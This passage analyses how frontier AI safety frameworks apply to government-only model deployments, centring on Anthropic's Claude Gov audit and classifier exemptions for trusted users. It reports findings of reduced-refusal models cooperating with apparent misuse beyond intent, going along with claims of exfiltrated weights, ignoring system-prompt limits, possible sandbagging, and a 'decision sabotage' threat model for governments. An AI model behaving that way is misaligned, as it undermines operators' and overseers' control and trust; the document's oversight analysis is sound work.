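An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, left room for government-only releases without review. It required a safety case for models with dangerous capabilities, meaning a reasoned argument that the company had reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body would review the argument, with "general availability deployment occurring only if it is approved" (Google DeepMind, 2025). General availability in the software industry means opening a product to all customers, so a model supplied only to an intelligence agency would never reach that stage.

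Later versions use broader wording. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) required a risk assessment for the first "external deployment" of a new frontier model. It applied safeguards against dangerous AI research capabilities to both external deployment and "large scale internal deployment". The rules for external deployment applied whether or not Google also used the model at large scale internally.

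Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April and was still the latest on the company's list in July. If a model has reached a threshold for misuse, external deployments may "take place only after" a governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. The glossary added in this version defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google". Such entities include air forces and intelligence agencies.

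Google's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, concern severe harm involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, or AI research. Version 3.1 added lower Tracked Capability Levels for some risks that are significant but not severe. A model at either level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and a model at a Critical Capability Level also needs a safety case.

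Google's weapons thresholds refer to help for "low to medium resourced actors", which does not describe a national intelligence agency. The cyber threshold has no such limit and is met if the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm. Google could therefore argue that its weapons thresholds don't cover a state laboratory, but the argument is weaker for an agency that wants to carry out cyberattacks.

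### When a private release counts as low-risk

Google's definition of external deployment includes "low-risk external deployments", which are "small scale and private releases restricted to particular external groups or organizations". Google gives the example of a release to a small number of trusted testers. For these releases, Google may skip testing whether a model has reached a threshold.

A model on a classified network could fit this description, because the release is private, goes to a particular organisation, and may have few users. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform would be much harder to describe as small. An operational intelligence unit also differs from a group of testers, though Google mentions testers only as an example.

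If Google skips the test, the governance function must still find that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold, and it needs a safety case if that threshold is a Critical Capability Level. This is fairly strict on paper. If Google supplied an untested model with the cyber safeguards off, it would have to assume that the model was dangerous and explain why giving it to the customer was still acceptable.

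Much would depend on how Google judged the customer. When assessing risk, Google DeepMind may consider the scope of a deployment, since small private ones "may pose substantially less risk" than large or public ones. This is reasonable for terrorism, where the number of people with access matters a great deal, but less so for a state cyber operation, in which a small team could cause enormous damage.

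Testing and operational use can also be hard to separate. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, it said it would work with government agencies to test the model's capabilities. An agency might first receive a model as a tester and later want to keep using it. Under its framework, Google should then reconsider whether the release is still low-risk, but no rule specifically covers a change of purpose.

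### Retrained versions of a Google model

Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so a version of Gemini that Google retrained for an agency would normally count as the same model as the public one. Google runs a new capability assessment only if a version has materially better capabilities and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

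Training a model to refuse less doesn't necessarily make it more capable, so Case B might not require new tests. But if refusals lowered the model's scores in Google's original tests, those scores would understate what the agency's version can do. Google says it tries to use suitable tools, computing power and other aids to bring out a model's abilities. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't specifically promise to test a version that almost never refuses.

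The review of safeguards is more clearly relevant to Case B. Google must decide whether it has reduced the likelihood of harm "from the proposed external deployment" to an acceptable level. If that decision relied on the model's refusals, it would not justify deploying the model without them. But Google doesn't say outright that each new customer needs a separate decision, and it might treat an agency as one more customer for a model it has already approved.

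### Who decides at Google

It is not clear who would make that decision, because Google refers throughout to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, welcomes the new thresholds and stronger security but objects that the governance section does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. This is a particular problem for government contracts, where a safety team might disagree with the people who manage the relationship with an important customer.

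Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while the company reviews applications built on the models through other processes (Google, 2026). A government product might therefore go through application review, especially if it used a model the forum had already approved. Its safety would then depend partly on whether the application reviewers recognised that missing filters or altered refusals had changed the risk.

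Google promises very little public reporting in its framework. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company aims to share relevant information with government authorities. In a government deployment, those authorities might include the customer. Google may also inform other organisations, but it has no equivalent of Anthropic's duty to publish regular Risk Reports.

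### Other developers

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety protocols, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR, the companies with published policies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

The list includes six of the eight suppliers in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks, counting xAI as part of SpaceX. The other two are Oracle and Reflection. Oracle's absence may matter little if it only hosts other companies' models. But a company that supplies its own model without a framework has no published thresholds or safeguards to apply to the agency's version, which is a more basic problem than an unclear scope clause.

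Having a safety policy doesn't settle whether it covers government deployments. Every policy in METR's first comparison, in August 2024, used capability thresholds, but a developer still has to specify which deployments need safeguards. For Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, a duty tied to external deployment would cover a government-only model more clearly than a duty tied to general release. Any provision that gives selected customers fuller functionality would also matter, because it could include an agency in the framework while exempting it from some safeguards.

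### Two ways to read silence

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mention governments in their frameworks as advisers, testers, recipients of safety information or possible thieves of model weights. Neither company says what happens when a government is the customer.

On one view, a general rule covers every customer unless the company makes an exception. The wording of the frameworks supports this. "Any" deployment includes a military one, and Google defines an external recipient very broadly. Both companies also included explicit exceptions. Google has one for low-risk releases, and OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without them. Neither company wrote an exception for armies or intelligence agencies, so it would be strange to assume one.

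The timing of Google's revisions strengthens the case that its framework covers government work. The Pentagon selected Google as a supplier in July 2025. Google revised its framework that September and again in April 2026, when it added the glossary, and neither revision excluded this work. OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence, because version 2 of its framework came out before the Pentagon selected OpenAI.

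The other view is that the companies wrote these rules for commercial releases and never meant them to cover custom deployments for governments. Many of the safeguards, such as banning accounts, checking identities and paying outsiders to find jailbreaks, make most sense for a commercial service with anonymous users. The threat models for biological weapons concern terrorists and people with limited resources. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no exception for lawful military action, so taken literally it would include thousands of enemy casualties in a war. A reader could reasonably conclude that the drafters weren't thinking about armed forces.

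This is a good argument for adjusting the safeguards on government deployments, but a weaker one for exempting those deployments from the framework. Both companies already adjust safeguards to the deployment, so they can treat an air force differently from an anonymous subscriber without an unwritten exemption. Excluding government work entirely would also remove protections against risks unrelated to terrorism. Someone could steal the weights from a government system, or a misaligned model could cause harm there without any malicious user.

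The first reading is therefore better for both frameworks. The rules are mostly voluntary and the companies interpret them themselves, so no court or regulator has to agree with that reading. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could decide that a particular government model is outside the framework, and the public might never learn that the group had considered the question.

In the table, "covered" means the developer's framework applies to the deployment. It doesn't mean the usual safeguards are required or that the public will see a report. The table assumes that the model may have reached a relevant threshold, and includes Anthropic's current policy for comparison.

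| Developer | A. Standard model, government cloud | B. Retrained model, classified network | C. Unreleased model above a threshold, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | **Covered:** "any new or updated deployment". An existing report may suffice. | **Covered:** a "significant change in the deployment conditions". Trust in the agency may replace refusals. | **Covered:** models it plans "to deploy externally". A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. |
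| Google DeepMind | **Covered:** "entities outside of Google". | **Covered:** the same words apply, but new capability tests may not be necessary. | **Covered:** the same words apply, but Google may skip capability tests if the release is "small scale and private". |
| Anthropic | **Covered:** the model is "publicly deployed". | **Unclear:** the promise of safeguards probably applies, but Risk Reports probably need not include the model. | **Unclear:** biological safeguards probably apply, but there is no cyber threshold, and reporting depends on Anthropic's internal use. |

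## How Claude Gov was tested

Claude Gov is the best-documented government-only model, though nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company has published an audit of one version for misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that originates in the model rather than in a user's request. Anthropic relies mainly on users' security clearances to prevent misuse.

### The June 2025 announcement

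According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using the models when the company announced them on 6 June 2025. Only people working in classified environments could use them. Anthropic had made the models better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, cybersecurity data, and languages that matter to national security. They also "refuse less when engaging with classified information". An ordinary model may treat a document with secret markings as a leak and decline to summarise it, even for an analyst whose job is to read such documents.

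Anthropic added that the models had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but the announcement contained no results. Even if the testing was the same, the models may have different safeguards from other Claude models. Anthropic could give two models the same virology test, find both dangerous, and put a classifier in front of only one. The results may also differ by design, since a model trained to refuse less should do worse on a test of refusals.

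Anthropic released some results eight months later in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it acknowledged that it had not previously published alignment results for Claude Gov. By then the main Claude Gov model was a lightly retrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic described this model's alignment as roughly in line with the public version's, but listed the alignment of other Claude Gov versions as "unknown".

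Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the models announced in June must have been built on earlier models. If agencies were still using any of the June models in February, Anthropic was supplying models whose alignment it listed as unknown. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of equal testing, unless "safety testing" in the announcement meant tests for dangerous capabilities and misuse, without an alignment audit.

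### What the audit found

Anthropic's main analysis of misalignment in February concerned Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It considered most other models no riskier because they had done similarly well in audits, were much less capable, or had fewer opportunities to cause harm. Claude Gov was one of two models that fitted these reasons least well. The other was a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to refuse less, for use in its own safety work. (An introductory passage calls it a version of Opus 4.5, but the section on its results refers to Opus 4.6.)

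Anthropic tested both with an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model, the investigator, puts the model under test into simulated situations to bring out bad behaviour, and another model scores the transcripts. The investigator in both cases was a version of Opus 4.5 with reduced refusals, which can play users with dangerous knowledge. Because of infrastructure limitations, Anthropic tested Claude Gov with an older, somewhat simpler setup and different comparison models. It believed that these changes made no important difference for a model of Claude Gov's abilities.

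| | Claude Gov (Sonnet 4.5) | Reduced-refusal Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Government work on classified networks | Dangerous-capability tests, training data for classifiers, simulated users |
| Refusals | Significantly more cooperation with apparent misuse | Almost no overt refusals |
| Deception and sabotage | Little or no change | Modest increase, within the very low range of recent models |
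| Character and welfare traits | Slight decline | Mild to moderate decline |
| Remarks about being in a test | Fewer | Fewer |
| Anthropic's conclusion | No specific concern about sabotage | Some mild concerns, but little sign of severe or covert problems |

The most important result for Claude Gov is in the row on refusals. Anthropic had meant to reduce refusals in classified government settings, but in some cases the model's cooperation went "beyond the behaviors we intended to reduce refusals for". The company thought the training might have generalised. It accepted that this could matter for misuse, but did not consider it very relevant to sabotage, the subject of that part of the report. Anthropic did not publish examples of the tasks and redacted part of the passage to protect intellectual property, so outsiders can't tell whether the unintended cooperation was trivial or serious.

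The drop in remarks about being in a test might mean that the audit was more realistic, or only that Claude Gov refused less, since Anthropic thinks that models discuss testing mostly when they are refusing something. Claude Gov may therefore have recognised the tests as often as Sonnet 4.5, whose remarks suggest that it did so unusually often. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it usually does.

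Anthropic's main worry about the reduced-refusal version of Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. If this version hid its biology capabilities, for example, the company would underestimate the danger of the public model too. The audit found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but the model had become much more lenient towards harmful behaviour when grading other models. It was also more willing to go along with instructions describing it as having already smuggled its weights out of the company.

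It also rarely refused even when its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, told it to. Anthropic reported no such result for Claude Gov, which had much less of its refusal behaviour removed. But if Claude Gov has the same tendency to some degree, an agency could not rely on a system prompt to limit what its staff do with the model. Anthropic can tolerate this in its own version because it generally keeps that model away from coding tools and ordinary advice work, whereas agencies use Claude Gov for real work.

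### How much the audit can establish

Anthropic chose a light test because it had made only small changes to Sonnet 4.5 in retraining, and that model had already been through a full alignment assessment. It expected the earlier evidence on capabilities, behaviour during training and, to a lesser extent, the model's internal states to still apply. It also thought it fairly unlikely that the model's tendency to scheme had changed in a dramatic but subtle way.

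These are reasonable assumptions, but Anthropic was more cautious elsewhere in the report. It wrote that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", and that without further investigation its conclusions might not hold for a newly fine-tuned model in broad use. It exempted only very small changes that used less than 5% of the original model's fine-tuning compute and gave no reason to expect a substantial change in behaviour.

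Anthropic suggested that a light audit of a new model closely related to Opus 4.6 might have three parts: the automated behavioural audit, a review of the training data, and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. For Claude Gov, the company relied only on the behavioural audit. The three parts were an example, not a rule, but the check on Claude Gov was thin by that standard. A review of the training data would have been especially useful, because the retraining is what distinguishes Claude Gov from a model Anthropic had already studied.

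Outside scrutiny of this audit has also been limited. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text. In May, METR (2026) reviewed only the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. Neither was a review of the Claude Gov audit.

### Sabotage of decisions within governments

Anthropic also considered what a misaligned model might do inside a government. In "decision sabotage", a model uses its influence over the information and ideas that reach senior officials to steer government actions towards its own ends. Anthropic believed that governments accounted for a large majority of the sabotage risk from uses of its models outside frontier AI developers.

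The concern predates the February report. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute to a later catastrophe. The full pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) already included decision sabotage within major governments as a pathway to harm. METR saw all the redacted text and could comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The pilot described the risk in the summer of 2025, when agencies were already using Claude Gov, but it focused on Claude Opus 4. The February report added a direct test of a government model.

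In February, Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking the risk from decision sabotage was low, and rated how much weight each could bear.

**Lack of propensity (strong).** The company did not believe that Opus 4.6 had consistent goals that would lead it to sabotage decisions. To influence a government, a model would have to slant its advice repeatedly in many contexts, and a tendency that common should show up in tests. The evidence specific to government settings came from "a few very lightweight assessments" within the behavioural audit.

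This reasoning works less well for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an adversary plants in a model and can later trigger. A model with a backdoor could behave normally in every test that lacked the trigger. Anthropic had seen no successful attack of this kind and thought such an attack was unlikely to work. But it conceded that its limited view of government use made it harder to test models under conditions realistic enough for it to be confident of catching a backdoor.

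**Restricted use (moderate).** Anthropic expected governments to adopt AI cautiously, partly because AI was not known for being highly reliable. That expectation soon became outdated. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026), use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in the year to October 2026, and about 500 federal, state and local government organisations now use it. Weekly users of Claude for Government, a product separate from the Claude Gov models, had increased about eightfold since February.

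These figures do not show that Claude shapes important decisions, since thousands of people at an agency could be using it just to summarise forms. But Anthropic had said that its analysis would be called into doubt by credible evidence that any system based on a language model, not just Claude, could heavily influence high-stakes decisions in a major government where Claude was deployed. Claude Gov may be closer to that point than its number of users suggests, because Anthropic advertised it for strategic planning, intelligence analysis and threat assessment.

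Monitoring is weak because Anthropic cannot monitor other organisations as closely as it monitors itself. It hoped that the people running the model would notice steps towards catastrophic harm, either in the model's visible reasoning or because its recommendations were clumsy or inexplicable. For Claude Gov, Anthropic stated that it did "not currently monitor usage".

That matters because the wider case against sabotage assumed that many people could see what the models were doing. Anthropic wrote that the case might fail if it deployed a new model where a sabotage pathway clearly applied and fewer than 25 technical staff had meaningful visibility into the model's behaviour. A secret government deployment could easily have fewer than 25, unless the agency's own technical staff count.

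The analysis of decision sabotage was about Opus 4.6, so it applies only indirectly to Claude Gov. Claude Gov's base model was less capable, which should make subtle and sustained manipulation harder. But Claude Gov works with more sensitive material, and Anthropic has less information about how people use it. The audit found little or no change in deception and sabotage, which is the best direct evidence that retraining did not make the problem worse.

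### Whether Anthropic assessed misuse safeguards

The February report covers misuse of Claude Gov mainly in its analysis of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gives a derivative model the same protection level as the model it is based on, so the Sonnet 4.5 version of Claude Gov falls under ASL-3.

Anthropic had good reason for this classification. On one test of whether a model could complete the steps for acquiring a pathogen, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, above the ASL-3 threshold of 0.8 and higher than Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not report a separate result for Claude Gov, whose capabilities it described as "presumably similar" to those of its base models. That is a sensible guess for a lightly retrained model, but agencies would encounter fewer refusals when using those capabilities.

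Anthropic was willing to supply Claude Gov on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds "without classifier guards required", though this wording doesn't rule out an agency choosing to run them. The company justified the exemption by citing the vetting of cleared users and the security of the networks, rather than tests of how the model responds to dangerous requests. It published no evidence of how well the safeguards around Claude Gov prevent misuse.

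Anthropic checks its commercial channels more directly. It regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to models hosted by Amazon and Google to verify that the classifiers block the same content everywhere. Such a test would reveal little about a deployment where classifiers are optional.

The report's argument about trusted users is incomplete for Claude Gov. Anthropic considered it unlikely that someone would exploit an exemption to build a biological weapon, partly because of "ongoing monitoring of usage by trusted customers". But it did not monitor Claude Gov, one of the two most notable exemptions on its list. Government vetting may well make up for this, and an agency may do its own monitoring, but neither is the protection Anthropic cited, and the company published no evidence that would let an outsider compare them.

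In August, Anthropic changed its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low", as thezvi notes. According to The Next Web, it did so because of the contractor traffic that had run without classifiers, not because of anything about Claude Gov. The revision is still a reason for caution about the February assessment, which relied on the company's knowledge of where its safeguards were running.

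The report's main threat models did not include hacking by users, even though Anthropic had promoted Claude Gov for its understanding of cybersecurity data. The behavioural audit may have included some requests for help with cyberattacks, but the published results don't separate cooperation with hacking from other kinds of apparent misuse. The results are therefore of little use in judging Case C, where an intelligence agency wants a model without its cyber safeguards.

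### Newer models

The February audit covers one retrained version of a model from 2025. Axios reported that by August, Anthropic had raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic still listed undermining government decisions as one of eight pathways to harm. In the August report, it argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment was less likely to come from external use than from use inside the company. The report's section on misalignment in all models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2 is at most two pages long, compared with about three for the equivalent section in February.

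Anthropic also offers government customers much more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), verified public-sector security teams can use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud region for sensitive US government work. These models have the same names as Anthropic's standard models, so this deployment looks more like Case A than Case B, and the tests from the models' main releases are more informative here than the Claude Gov audit.

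If Anthropic retrained one of them for a classified network, the company's reasoning in February implies that the new version would need its own audit before broad use.

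## Exemptions for trusted users

Anthropic could supply Claude Gov without requiring classifiers and still comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the policy allows the company to relax safeguards for users it trusts. The framework still covers an agency with such an exemption. How much protection remains depends on what the developer replaces the missing safeguards with and what it has to prove about the replacement.

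### The test in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set seven criteria for the deployment safeguards on a model that might help amateurs make biological weapons. The criterion on trusted users required Anthropic to decide in advance when it could share a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and to demonstrate that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". The suggested controls were vetting users, securing their access, monitoring them, keeping logs and preparing a response to incidents.

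Suppose a vaccine laboratory wanted a model without the classifier that blocks questions about dangerous viruses. Anthropic would check the request against its criteria. It would then have to show that other safeguards, such as identity checks on the scientists and regular review of their conversations, made catastrophic misuse about as unlikely as the classifier had. If it could, the unfiltered model would meet the standard without Anthropic waiving any rule. The criterion didn't restrict who could be a trusted user, so Anthropic could apply the same reasoning to a defence ministry.

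The test's list of controls was only a suggestion, so Anthropic could leave out monitoring if it thought the other controls were sufficient. A separate criterion required red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, to show that attackers could not consistently get dangerous help. But that criterion applied only to "generally accessible systems", so it did not cover a closed channel for vetted users.

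It was also unclear what the other controls had to be equivalent to. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) said it was difficult to set a precise target for how robust the company's safeguards should be. Anthropic adopted a mostly qualitative standard of identifying the most likely ways AI could help someone make a weapon and putting significant obstacles in their way. Under that standard, it probably had to show only that vetting was a significant obstacle too, not that it would stop as many attacks as a classifier. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the case was good enough and had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

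### Who gets an exemption

In October 2024, before any of its models needed the stricter protections, Anthropic said it planned to judge partners on their overall trustworthiness and on whether their use of the model was beneficial, giving safety testing as an example. It called this vetting a "compensating control".

By May 2025 the conditions were more specific. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a customer needed an established relationship with the company, proof that it was a legitimate organisation, basic security, and a record of following the usage policy. The exemptions covered only some classifier actions. Anthropic continued to monitor exempt users and reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on if it found misuse.

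Anthropic tightened these rules in November 2025. It stopped exempting large organisations as a whole and instead exempted individual employees who could show that they needed an exemption. It also started asking whether an organisation's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. By February 2026, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and most of the other exemptions went to a few hundred users in total.

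Claude Gov's exemption was much broader. Anthropic was willing to extend it to as many authorised users as it had capacity for, and noted that millions of people hold US Secret or Top Secret clearances. It described two conditions, a clearance and access to the right network, and no separate check that a user's work called for unfiltered answers about biology. Since the government grants clearances, Anthropic had largely left its customer to vet individual users.

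Anthropic had also weakened one of its general controls. In 2025 it treated offline monitoring, in which slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, as an important backstop. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this because the results were not actionable enough. It still cited monitoring of trusted customers, which presumably took some other form.

### What version 3.4 keeps

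Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reduces the criterion to a phrase. The ASL-3 protections that the company promises to maintain or improve include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The policy no longer requires Anthropic to set criteria for exemptions or demonstrate that the remaining controls provide equivalent assurance.

Part of the old test arguably remains in more general promises. Anthropic promises to keep its measures at least as robust over time, and careless exemptions would make them less robust. It also expects to keep meeting its own recommendation that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument should cover exempt users, since they are individuals too.

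But these promises concern the protections as a whole. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to justify the replacement controls for trusted users separately. Under version 3.4, it could treat an agency's unfiltered model as a small exception within a system that works well enough overall. This is much easier to justify, especially when the agency has far fewer users than the publicly available service.

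### Current programmes

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a clear example of trusted access. They are the same model with different safeguards and different permitted users, so Anthropic's capability tests are relevant to both. Anthropic can also restore a filter if a customer abuses its access. By contrast, Anthropic retrained the Claude Gov model itself to refuse less, and turning on a classifier would not undo the retraining.

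A developer can also reduce the need for exemptions by making its filters more precise. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules on which biology content to allow, and retrained the classifier. The classifier now blocks many fewer harmless requests but still generally triggers on dual-use research, work that could be used for protection or attack. Biodefence involves a lot of dual-use research, so a government laboratory might still need an exemption.

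Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for security professionals, including those in the US public sector. OpenAI has an equivalent program, Trusted Access for Cyber, and offers similar access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology model. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (8 July 2026) that it had set up cyber partnerships with eight countries and several EU institutions within a month.

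| Programme | Field | Government users |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Defensive cybersecurity | Initially a small number of trusted partners, which Anthropic did not name |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Cybersecurity | Verified US public-sector security teams |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Cybersecurity | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, and EU institutions such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA |
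| GPT-Rosalind trusted access (OpenAI) | Biology | Selected US and allied partners in public health and biodefence |

These programmes are mainly for defensive work, but defensive use is hard to verify because a software flaw that a model finds for a ministry to repair is also one that someone could exploit. OpenAI names its partners but does not say which safeguards it relaxes for each, so the list does not show how permissive each country's model is.

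OpenAI's programmes fit the "trust-based access" argument in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's old criterion was stricter than that argument because it compared the replacement controls with those the company had removed.

### The argument for trusting an agency

No developer has published a full argument that a government agency qualifies as a trusted user. Anthropic's reasons for exempting Claude Gov, together with the threat models in the frameworks, suggest one with four premises:

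1. The danger comes from malicious outsiders, such as terrorists.
2. Vetting keeps those people away from the model.
3. The remaining controls provide as much protection as the safeguards that the developer removed.
4. The agency's own purposes are not part of the risk.

If all four are true, removing the safeguards for an agency does not increase the risk the framework is meant to control. The argument is strongest for known biological weapons and weaker for more capable models and for cyber operations.

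### Whether the danger comes only from outsiders

For known biological weapons, the frameworks focus on outsiders. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical training. A state laboratory already employs experts, so a model that can raise a novice to expert level helps it much less than it would help a terrorist.

thezvi objects that this underrates the help experts can get, because making a task much easier still matters when a group could have managed it anyway. The objection is particularly strong in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company measures how much AI adds to an attack by its speed, scale and depth. A skilled team can gain on all of these.

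Anthropic's own policies also treat states as a source of danger at higher capability levels. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy included a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report cited credible evidence that secret chemical and biological weapons programmes exist despite international prohibitions.

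Version 3.4 goes further for models that can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers argue convincingly that these models will not greatly raise the chance of any user causing a catastrophe, even a user backed by a leading state. It also recommends protection against malicious insiders, and would apply controls even to a developer's chief executive. A developer that followed this advice could not exempt an agency just because it was part of a friendly government. The recommendation is more lenient toward some actors, but only on the security of model weights, and only if a credible industry-wide safety regime binds them.

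### Whether vetting is enough

US security clearances are probably a better check on individuals than anything an AI company could do itself. They involve substantial initial vetting and continuing review, and people can use Claude Gov only from approved locations on isolated networks. An impostor would find it much harder to gain access than to open a commercial account.

The isolation also protects against stolen access, because a leaked credential would be much less useful to an outsider who could not reach the network the model ran on. After a tip-off in April 2026, Anthropic found that a few people working for its data-labelling vendors had used a flaw to get an API key, the credential that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. Anthropic contained the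 problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Vetting is less effective against people who become dangerous after they pass it, and a person can hold a clearance for work that has nothing to do with biology. Anthropic addresses this by exempting only employees who need it, which keeps the number of exempt people small. Even if only one cleared person in a million were dangerous, a pool of several million would still contain a few. Most cleared people will never use Claude Gov, but the terms Anthropic described set no fixed limit on how many can.

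### Whether the remaining controls are equivalent

Vetting and classifiers are hard to compare because they reduce different parts of the risk. Let N be the number of people with access to a model, p the fraction who would try to use it to make a weapon, and q the chance that such a person gets the help they need. The expected number of people who get dangerous help is N × p × q. Vetting reduces p, limits on access reduce N, and a classifier reduces q. If removing the classifier makes q 50 times larger, N × p has to be 50 times smaller to keep the risk the same.

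Anthropic gathered some evidence of how much a classifier reduces q by inviting the public to try to get past an early version that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first of eight questions, only four got answers to all eight, and each of them needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The answers were usually less detailed than those of a model without safeguards. Anthropic did not deploy this version, and it warned that the smaller classifiers in its products might be easier to get past.

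An outsider would probably find it harder to get a security clearance than to spend 33 hours attacking a classifier, so against outsiders the government's controls could well be equivalent or better. But without the classifier, a malicious employee who already has a clearance faces no comparable obstacle except any refusals that remain in the model. Monitoring would be the natural replacement, because of the controls listed in version 2.2, it is the best suited to showing what a vetted person does with the model. Anthropic did not monitor Claude Gov, so whether the controls there are equivalent depends on the agency monitoring its own staff.

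### Whether the agency's purposes are a risk

Developers consider a customer's purposes when they decide whom to trust. Anthropic has asked about beneficial use since its 2024 plan, and about an organisation's potential for harm since November 2025. A public health laboratory should pass both tests easily. It is harder to say whether an agency that wants to break into foreign computer systems should pass, even if the law allows the intrusion.

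The answer also seems to depend on the country. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that a link to a military research institute made one research proposal look more questionable to Anthropic. By contrast, working for the US military or intelligence services helps qualify someone for access to Claude Gov. Anthropic may have had good reasons to treat the two differently, such as the content of the proposal or what it knew about the institute. But a developer that makes this distinction is judging which governments will use dangerous capabilities responsibly, and the frameworks contain no test for that.

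In Case A, where an agency buys a standard model through a government cloud, the argument supports limited exemptions for staff who need them. It could also support exemptions in Case B, a retrained model on a classified network, if the agency monitors its users and Anthropic's concern is known biological weapons. It does not work well for Case C, where an intelligence agency wants an unreleased model without cyber safeguards. The agency itself may intend to carry out the attacks those safeguards exist to prevent, and vetting its employees would not change that intention.

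### The contractor classifier gap

Even a sound argument for an exemption depends on the developer knowing where its safeguards are off. Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure showed that a developer may not know this. For eleven months, the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors generated about 133 million exchanges.

The Next Web reports that a software flag meant only for internal use turned off the blocking, as well as the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

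Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

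The review is good evidence that little harm resulted, but the gap lasted almost a year. Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the classifiers were off. It regularly tested the classifiers on its commercial channels, but had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. thezvi thought the duration and scale of the mistake mattered as much as the mistake itself, and agreed with Anthropic that there could well be similar gaps it hasn't found.

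The comparison with government exemptions is imperfect. Anthropic exempted Claude Gov deliberately, disclosed the exemption, and relied on much stricter vetting. But Anthropic could investigate the contractor traffic because it still had the transcripts. A similar review of Claude Gov would be possible only if the agency had kept its users' conversations and let someone search them for misuse.

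## Governments that want the capabilities frameworks treat as dangerous

An exemption for a trusted agency is hardest to justify when the agency wants the ability that makes the model dangerous. Developers worry about models that can break into computer systems, help design weapons, or do research much faster than human teams. All of this is ordinary government work. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic listed cyber operations, surveillance and conventional weapons development among the kinds of misuse it had disrupted since December 2025, but governments do all three, often lawfully.

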